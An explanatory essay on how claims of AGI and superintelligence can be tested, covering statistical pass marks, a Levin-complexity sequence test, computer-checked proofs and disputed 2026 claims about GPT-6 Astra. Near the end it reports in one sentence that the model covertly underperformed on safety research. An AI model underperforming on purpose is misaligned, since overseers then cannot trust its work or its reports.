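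Genewein and colleagues expect this to be a higher threshold than the 2010 version, and potentially much higher if people can keep using AI to extend their own abilities. They decided against using it, partly because readers might wrongly infer from the name that people would have no role left. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to direct the system towards results people find worthwhile.

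For a tester, though, it has a practical advantage, because both halves of the comparison can use real people and present-day technology. But a system can easily pass by accident. On a saturated test, the system scores close to 100% with or without help, and a small test may have too few tasks to show a clear difference. The tester would need tasks that leave plenty of room for improvement, and enough of them to rule out a gain of, say, more than one percentage point.

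### A lead that is significant but small

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, published in November 2025, turns the comparison with expert groups into a formula. The tester sorts tasks into families, such as software or law, and gives each task to both the system and a team of experts under the same conditions. The margin for a family is

m = d / (s / √n)

where d is the system's average lead, s is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The suggested pass mark is a margin of 2, which corresponds roughly to the usual 95% standard for statistical significance.

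If a system leads the experts by an average of five points out of 100 across 64 tasks, and its leads have a standard deviation of 20, then m = 5 / (20/√64) = 2 and the system passes. But few people would say it far exceeds the experts. If the leads follow a normal distribution, it does better than them on only about 60% of the tasks.

The margin also depends heavily on the length of the test. With the same standard deviation of 20, it gives these results:

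| Average lead | Tasks in the family | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 64 | 2.0 | Pass |
| 0.5 points | 6,400 | 2.0 | Pass |
| 15 points | 5 | 1.7 | Fail |

Statistical significance shows that a lead is probably real but doesn't measure its size, so a lead of half a point passes on a long test while one thirty times as large fails on a short test. To establish both, a tester could require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed a stated size. In the first row, that interval runs from about 0 to 10 points, so the system couldn't meet even a modest requirement.

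The margin is one of six conditions in the paper's definition of superintelligence. The others include high scores for coordination and cost-effectiveness, a steady supply of useful new tools, and self-improvement that mostly isn't slowing down. One condition requires the system's overall index to be two fixed steps above the level for full AGI. In one version, each step divides the distance to a perfect score by about 2.7, so a system that counted as full AGI at 0.90 would need about 0.986.

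This helps less than it seems to, because the index stops at 1. If testers set the top of each scale at the performance of an expert team, as the paper suggests they could, a system that matches the team and one that is a thousand times better both score 1. A ratio, such as the tenfold speed advantage that Genewein and colleagues suggest, has no upper limit.

The paper also contains a proof that a "baby AGI", two levels below superintelligence, will reach the top level with finite resources. The proof assumes that every score below its threshold and every margin below the pass mark keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate. Anything that always rises at a minimum rate must eventually reach any fixed level, so the conclusion is largely built into the assumptions. It is an open question whether a real system's scores would keep rising this way.

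### Superintelligence as a legal term

US politicians use "superintelligence" for systems far below any of these thresholds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines it as AI that can either "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to reach human performance.

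Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as covering AI that exceeds human cognition, but the sponsors' wording includes the word "match", so the ban would also cover a system that only equalled people, which most researchers would call AGI.

The bill, which has not become law, would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, lists the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research as the first. Another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

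Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already developed, because its sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That seems right if a system only has to automate part of the research. OpenAI's agents already do some research tasks without help, so a court might have to decide how much a system must automate. The trait of deceiving humans could cover still more systems, since even ELIZA fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

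A low threshold can still make sense in a law meant to stop development before superintelligence arrives, just as a speed limit is set well below the speed at which every driver would crash. But exceeding that threshold does not show that a system is superintelligent.

The US government uses the term even more loosely. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. On 29 September, an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name covers everything the old one did, including spam filters. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency last modified the day after the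 order, describes ordinary work on AI research, testing and standards.

Britain also has a bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. News that a government has banned, bought or regulated superintelligence can mislead readers about what machines can do unless they check how the term is defined.

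### Setting questions that the examiner can't answer

Once a system is better than its examiners, they may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a plausible mistake. They can still test it on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, someone who sets a combination lock doesn't have to search for the combination, and can see at once whether another person has opened it. If the combination is long enough, nobody could open the lock by guessing.

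Hernández-Orallo builds a test on this idea using *inverse problems*, in which the examinee sees a result and must work out what produced it. The examiner generates the question from a rule, and so already knows the answer, but must still measure how hard the question is before anyone has solved it.

Levin complexity provides a measure. For an object x it is

Kt(x) = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

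where p is any program that produces x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes to run. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length. Suppose one program for a sequence is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, while another is 25 bits long and takes 8 steps. The first has a total of 20 + 10, or 30, and the second has 25 + 3, or 28. The second sets the Levin complexity even though it is longer, unless some other program does better still.

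The sum reflects the work of searching for the program. There are about 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so a solver that runs each one for τ steps needs about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. Each extra bit of Levin complexity therefore doubles the number of steps, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

### The 2026 C-test

The original C-test, from 1998, used letter sequences and programs for a very simple computer. Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, appeared in October 2026 and uses a language model as the computer and ordinary English as the programming language. An item goes through five stages:

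1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invents a rule, such as the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element. It works from a list of themes and aims for a set number of facts to recall and operations to perform.
2. The same model follows the rule several times to check that it gives a consistent sequence. This one begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F.
3. The model looks for rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. "Repeat H, H, L, B, B, C forever" fits the first six letters, so the examinee has to see more than six. If a rival of similar simplicity survives, the item fails.
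4. A small model, the reference machine, must produce the next terms when it gets the visible ones and a hint, such as "chemical elements". This certifies that the item has a solution and sets its difficulty.
5. The examinee sees the visible terms with no hint and must give the next five. A single wrong term makes the answer wrong.

The third stage matters because many sequences have more than one sensible continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if each letter appears one more time than the last, but d if every letter after a appears twice. An examiner who accepted only one of these would mark some well-reasoned answers wrong.

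An item's difficulty is the surprise of the least surprising hint that works, measured in bits, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the reference machine uses to reach the answer. A hint's surprise depends on how probable the reference machine finds its words after the visible terms. If the machine gives a hint a probability of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, the hint adds 20 bits. If the machine then uses 1,024 tokens, those add 10 bits, and the item's difficulty is 30 bits. If the machine reaches the answer without a hint, the difficulty is only the logarithm of the number of tokens.

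Gemini produced 151 items. Of these, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 had no close rival under the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, and 51 received a certificate. Hernández-Orallo tested twelve models on these 51 items, from the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success on it was −0.79, where −1 would mean that models always did worse on a harder item. For the ten models that are also in Epoch AI's index, the correlation between their measured abilities and their index scores was 0.76.

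These results support the difficulty scale but only weakly support the theory behind it. The length of the hint alone, without running time, had a correlation of −0.78, so including running time, which distinguishes Levin complexity from Kolmogorov complexity, made almost no difference. Even a simple measure of how surprising the visible terms were had a correlation of −0.68.

### Beyond the strongest model

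The C-test measures a model's ability in bits, as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the twelve models tested. Its fitted success rate fell below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item was at 380 bits. The items in between could measure a system well beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 14-billion-parameter model that certified them all is much weaker than the system being tested. Hernández-Orallo says there are few items in this range.

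The size of the region depends on the reference machine. Each ability below is the midpoint between the difficulty at which GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate was two thirds and the difficulty at which it was one third.

| Reference machine | Certified items | GPT-5.6 Sol's ability | Success falls below one third | Hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | About 160 bits | 190 bits | 380 bits |
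| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | About 150 bits | 178 bits | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | About 240 bits | 283 bits | 190 bits |

With Phi-4, the region shrinks from 190 bits to 9. With Qwen3-8B, it disappears because the curve reaches one third only beyond the hardest item. The ranking also changes a little. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 10 to 20 bits under Qwen3-14B, but all three are almost level under Phi-4. The Legg-Hutter score has the same weakness, since it also depends on the choice of reference machine. A language model is at least a more sensible choice than an arbitrary computer, because rules that people find natural take fewer bits to state. But it also builds in a bias towards English and Western culture, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges.

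A more serious problem for testing superintelligence is that the search for rival rules may miss some. The definition requires that no rule of similar simplicity continues the sequence differently, but the procedure checks only the rivals that Gemini 3.6 Flash proposes. A much cleverer examinee might find a simpler rule that Gemini did not propose, answer accordingly and lose the mark. The more a system exceeds the test's makers in ability, the more often this could happen. A tester could reduce the risk by asking the examinee to state its rule, then checking whether the rule fits the sequence and how simple it is.

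Continuing lists is also a narrow activity. It requires knowledge and spotting patterns, but not persuading anyone, running a laboratory or noticing that a plan has stopped working. Hernández-Orallo proposes interactive games as a next step. No one has reported human scores on the 51 items, so the test can show that one machine is far above another, but not how either compares with people. Testing GPT-6 and its successors, which were not among the twelve models, would be a good check on whether the hard end of the scale works as predicted.

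A rival test, SuperARC, also came out in 2026. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present it as a test for artificial superintelligence based on compressing and predicting sequences. Its main finding was that language models, when asked for the pattern behind a sequence, mostly gave the equivalent of an instruction to print it. According to Hernández-Orallo, SuperARC uses a fixed collection of mostly binary sequences and doesn't rule out rival continuations. He is a competitor, so the criticism deserves some caution, but a fixed collection can leak into training data and a short binary string can have many reasonable continuations. One advantage of binary strings is that a system gains nothing from knowing historical facts.

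### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers much harder problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the one they intended, but they don't have to follow the proof. This is why two results from 2026 are among the best evidence about whether machines can exceed human ability.

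The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for a person to read in any reasonable time, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

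The other result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

This evidence of depth is about as strong as a single problem can provide. Generations of the best mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, so whoever or whatever did most of the work of proving it exceeded the best individuals at that task. It is harder to say whether it also exceeded the expert group in the 2010 definition, because nobody ever assigned tens of thousands of coordinated mathematicians to the problem for ten years. The long record of failure makes it plausible that such a group would also have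 failed.

The two proofs are weaker evidence of breadth. Number theory and fluid equations are far apart, but both are mathematics, and different companies' systems produced the proofs, so they can't be counted as one system's achievements. Genewein and colleagues mention other recent AI achievements, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. These widen the range, but a computer can largely check all of this work, which it can't do for a hospital's twenty-year plan. In October, between the two announcements, OpenAI's agents were also still failing most coding tasks of one kind inside the company, so they were far from superhuman at everything.

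Companies also announce successes more readily than failures. Solving three famous problems is much stronger evidence of a system's ability if it tried four than if it tried four hundred. Testing the system on a list of open problems from many fields, published before the attempt, would show its success rate.

The Riemann proof also had a human guide. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The achievement therefore belongs to a person and a machine together, and the Lean certificate can't show how much each contributed. To test whether Claude has reached the threshold at which people have nothing to add, researchers could give it comparable open problems alone, with an expert guide, and with a guide who knows no advanced mathematics, then compare the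 results. If the expert makes no difference, the case for crediting the machine is much stronger.

People disagree about where the idea for the Navier–Stokes work came from. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents showed great skill in carrying out an approach that people had found, whereas they may have shown originality too if OpenAI is right. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

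A last difficulty, raised by the 10,000 agents, is deciding when a collective counts as more intelligent than its members. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) require a group to outperform its best member working alone. They tested MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, by posting 2,158 very hard exam questions. The agents ignored 98.4% of the posts, and their discussions correctly answered 0.14% of the questions, compared with 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. On the 35 questions that attracted comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time and Claude 20%.

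Even simple cooperation was rare. When the researchers started a counting game in which each agent only had to post the next number, 35 of 50 posts got no reply. Nobody had told these agents to work together, so the result is only weak evidence about teams with a shared goal. It does show that putting many capable agents together does not automatically create a superintelligence.

OpenAI's agents clearly achieved more, but their success doesn't by itself show that they cooperated either. Suppose 10,000 agents work separately on a problem and each has a one in 5,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and a proof checker will identify the correct solution. To find out whether cooperation helped, a tester could run the same number of agents again on similar problems without letting them communicate.

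## Judging a claim that general intelligence has arrived

In September 2026, senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia suggested that AGI had arrived. Both pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, so their claims are a good test case for the criteria.

### What the two executives claimed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

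In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman put the claim slightly differently, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably "cross most people's AGI threshold". Researchers could test this by asking a sample of people to write down their thresholds and then checking the model against each one. A personal belief, or a guess about how people will look back on 2026, is much harder to check.

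Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote more bluntly on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra.

In March, Huang had defined AGI on a podcast as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this definition. One analyst told Roytburg that Astra could create such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it. The definition at least provides a test that a system can fail. But a company's value also depends on luck and investors' moods, and one successful company would be little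 evidence of broad ability.

Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, since Nvidia sells the chips. His claim could still be true, but the incentive is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

### Which tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to supply that evidence on 10 September. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man's statement gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The paper therefore compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers had already proposed.

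Some results came from Astra itself, including those on the ARC-AGI-3 games and the computer-use benchmarks. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and, with tools allowed, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark for AGI, so the scores don't settle whether Astra has reached it.

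For two older proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. A newer model would probably do at least as well, but it might not, because GPT-4.5 needed a persona to win and a developer could train its successor to sound less human.

A system passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something that its designers can't explain by its design. The verdict depends on what counts as an explanation. Nobody at OpenAI can trace exactly why a model wrote a particular poem, so almost any poem might pass if that is the standard. But nothing a language model writes could pass if "we trained it to predict text" is a sufficient explanation.

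The AGI Society found that no one had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions. These include Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot must earn a university degree. Astra is software, so someone would have to connect it to a robot before it could take either test.

More surprisingly, nobody seems to have published results for Astra on the two most detailed comparisons with human abilities, although neither requires a robot. Astra launched without a GDPval result and still had none in late October, according to EconoTimes (2026). Missing results can't support a claim that general intelligence has arrived, though they don't show that Astra failed.

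### Crediting the right system

According to the AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published the proof within days of the two claims, so it was easy to mistake it for Astra's work. The AGI Society therefore warns against assuming that Astra has every ability that OpenAI's different systems have shown.

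The proof is relevant to a different claim, that *OpenAI* had reached AGI. If Brockman meant this, the internal model might be the better candidate. But anyone who argues this has to test the internal model on everything else too, and can't use Astra's scores in place of missing results.

Critics can make the same mistake. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had not arrived, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move an old music library to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience with GPT-5.6 is only indirect evidence about Astra.

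The caution also applies to results published since. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's deliberately easy exam and earned the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but that figure covers the company's agents in general. OpenAI did report that GPT-6 Astra itself covertly underperformed on safety research, which is a reason to doubt that people could rely on it as they would on a colleague.

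Independent researchers and benchmark creators also warn that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October. This objection seems stronger against the tests OpenAI ran itself than against ARC-AGI-3, where Astra far outscored its predecessor even on the standard harness.

### The criteria side by side

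| Criterion | What it covers | What it leaves out | Evidence that it is valid | Easiest way to pass without the property | Works above human level? | Recent frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Short typed conversations | Most reasoning, long work, physical skill | Good for passing as human, weak for intelligence | Adopt a persona and make human-looking mistakes | No | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed; no result for Astra |
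| All computable tasks | Every environment a computer can simulate | Little in principle, but the simplest tasks get most of the weight | Proofs about ideal agents and small trials with simple ones | Choose a favourable reference machine | Yes, but nobody can compute the exact score | No score for any frontier model |
| Human abilities | About ten mental abilities | Physical skill, abilities people lack, transfer to new conditions | Strong in people, mostly unchecked in machines | Train on known tests and let strengths hide a gap | Barely, because scores stop near the top of the human range | GPT-5 scored 57%; no result for Astra |
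| Learning efficiency | Unfamiliar puzzles and small games | Conversation, physical skill, projects lasting weeks | A direct comparison with first-time human players, but little evidence about learning elsewhere | Practise on thousands of similar games | Slightly, because the score has a cap | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Belief revision | How answers change with the evidence | Inventing good hypotheses | Strong where an exact rule exists, weaker in science | Change the answer whenever someone questions it | Yes, where an exact rule exists | Claude Opus 5.5 weighed coin tosses well but often ignored reversed gene data; no result for Astra |
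| Real work | Paid work on a computer | Physical and unpaid work, most dealings with people | Tasks resemble real use, but few checks against results in the workplace | Combine many narrow programs | Partly, since time horizons have no ceiling but win rates do | Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench; no GDPval result |

Astra itself has results in only two of the six rows. Those results support a claim that it learns small games about as efficiently as people do and can complete some office tasks. They neither establish nor refute that it has roughly human-level ability across *most* cognitive tasks.

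Some empty cells matter more than others. People might do badly across all computable tasks, so Astra could too and still be an AGI. The missing profile of human abilities is a bigger problem, because AGI is usually defined by comparison with people.

That row also has the longest history of validation, though not for machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing, which already defined it.

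Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools, and therefore considers it a sociological comparison rather than a definition. This is a good objection to a claim like Huang's, but it is much weaker against a test that names its comparison group, as DeepMind's protocol does.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five requirements:

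- It has a test whose result other people can reproduce.
- It requires breadth, either across domains chosen in advance or through transfer to new conditions.
- It states whether the system must act autonomously. Either answer is fine, but silence gets a low rating.
- It specifies the standard or comparison group.
- Its meaning stays stable, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results.

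A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it and who can revise it. Aguilera Briones gives no total score, because a total would hide the differences.

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
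| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching human abilities (the ten-domain score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The charter gets only a partial rating for autonomy because it uses the words "highly autonomous" without giving a condition that anyone could check. The framework doesn't rate imitation, all computable tasks or belief revision.

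Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim only under the first definition in the table. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the "well-educated adult" from the ten-domain definition without requiring systems to match that adult in every domain.

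Borrowing a set of tasks can also make the standard too strict. Roytburg presents the ten tasks chosen by Marcus and Miles Brundage as a way to make the "well-educated adult" concrete, but one of them is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do.

The evidence for one of the framework's verdicts is now out of date. Aguilera Briones concluded that the claim did not meet the learning-efficiency definition, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra has since scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Whether Astra meets the definition depends on a pass mark for AGI, which ARC Prize has never set.

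That gap casts doubt on the "high" rating for ARC-AGI's test, and "partial" would be fairer. Under the framework's rules, a test gets only a partial rating if it leaves open something that could change the decision. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness moved Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so with a pass mark of 80%, the verdict would depend on the harness. Anyone who uses the same harness should get about the same score, but the framework is meant for judging whether a definition can produce a verdict, which requires a pass mark as well as a reproducible score.

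The framework's broader finding that no definition does best on every requirement would still hold if that rating changed. But the case for changing it suggests that two careful people could rate the same definition differently. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose and rated all the definitions, and that nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would agree.

### Whether AGI already exists

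Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models have human-level intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who helped run the Turing tests.) The four work at UC San Diego in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. According to Johnson's account for the university, the Comment grew out of a year of discussion.

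Some who claim that general intelligence has arrived start from Turing's 1950 paper and argue that today's systems would have satisfied him. The best systems do many of the clever things people do and aren't confined to one kind of problem. On this view, people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, so they should judge machines the same way.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026) rejects that symmetry in a published reply, *AI and the human mind*, arguing that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistically optimised prediction of text. Since that mechanism already explains what the models do, Vannacci sees no need to add intelligence to the explanation. Vannacci accepts that AGI may be possible, but would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

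This requirement seems impossible to meet. Every machine's behaviour comes from some mechanism, so under this requirement, better engineering knowledge would rule out intelligence however capable the machine became. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the human brain, and a calculator still adds even though its circuits fully explain its output. Vannacci's point is still a good warning against inferring a human-like process from human-like answers, which is why tests that remove or reverse the evidence are useful.

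*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Comment, makes a narrower objection. It argues that the four authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and that the question they ask is the bigger problem. The slip matters because "general intelligence" can mean something that comes in degrees. A six-year-old has general intelligence but wouldn't meet most definitions of AGI, so showing that a model has some general intelligence doesn't show that it has reached human level on most tasks.

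Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes the idea of degrees further. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system can be general without performing at a high level. Those models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. He suggests that learning to predict text makes a system able to do many other tasks because prediction requires so much knowledge of the world. Language is more separate from other abilities in people, since some patients who lose their words after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

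This position is closer to the sceptics' than it sounds, because someone can accept the "emerging AGI" label that DeepMind gave ChatGPT in 2023 and still deny that any system matches skilled adults at most tasks.

Two researchers who worked on AGI long before chatbots remain unconvinced. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Both are partly asking for more than human-level ability. A system that did everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would be a very strong candidate for AGI. His complaint about creativity is more relevant, since people invent things, but no test in the table measures invention well.

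Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of raising the standard for general intelligence towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the ten-domain definition but answered Huang with the harder list of ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage had chosen that list in advance, so they didn't write it to exclude Astra. Even under the ten-domain definition, Huang's claim can't be established until someone scores Astra on it.

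At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It considers an objection based on the universal approximation theorems, which prove that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide class of mathematical functions to any desired accuracy. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find such a network, so they don't prove that AGI is achievable. The argument for impossibility also has a gap, because a machine might match what people can do without modelling how they do it, as chess programs did. To test the thesis, its defenders would have to name an ordinary cognitive task that no machine will ever learn.

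Investors have reacted little so far. Halperin suggests watching real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates because he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to raise them by about one point. According to Roytburg, Astra's release added little to them. Other economists found that yields on long-term US government bonds have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. But interest rates reflect what investors expect AI's effect on growth to be, so they might stay flat because investors doubt the technology, had already priced it in, or think companies will be slow to use it.

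The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". That seems right, but anyone who claims that AGI has arrived can still commit to a set of tests.

### What to state beforehand

Anyone who plans to announce AGI should publish six things before running the tests:

1. The exact system, including its version, harness, tools, number of copies and budget.
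2. The tasks, how much each one counts, and which human abilities they leave out.
3. The comparison group, such as adults who finished secondary school or professionals in each field.
4. The pass mark, with a minimum score for each ability as well as an overall one.
5. How much help people may give, and whether the system must choose its own goals.
6. The result that would make the claimant withdraw the claim, and the name of an outside tester who will look for it.
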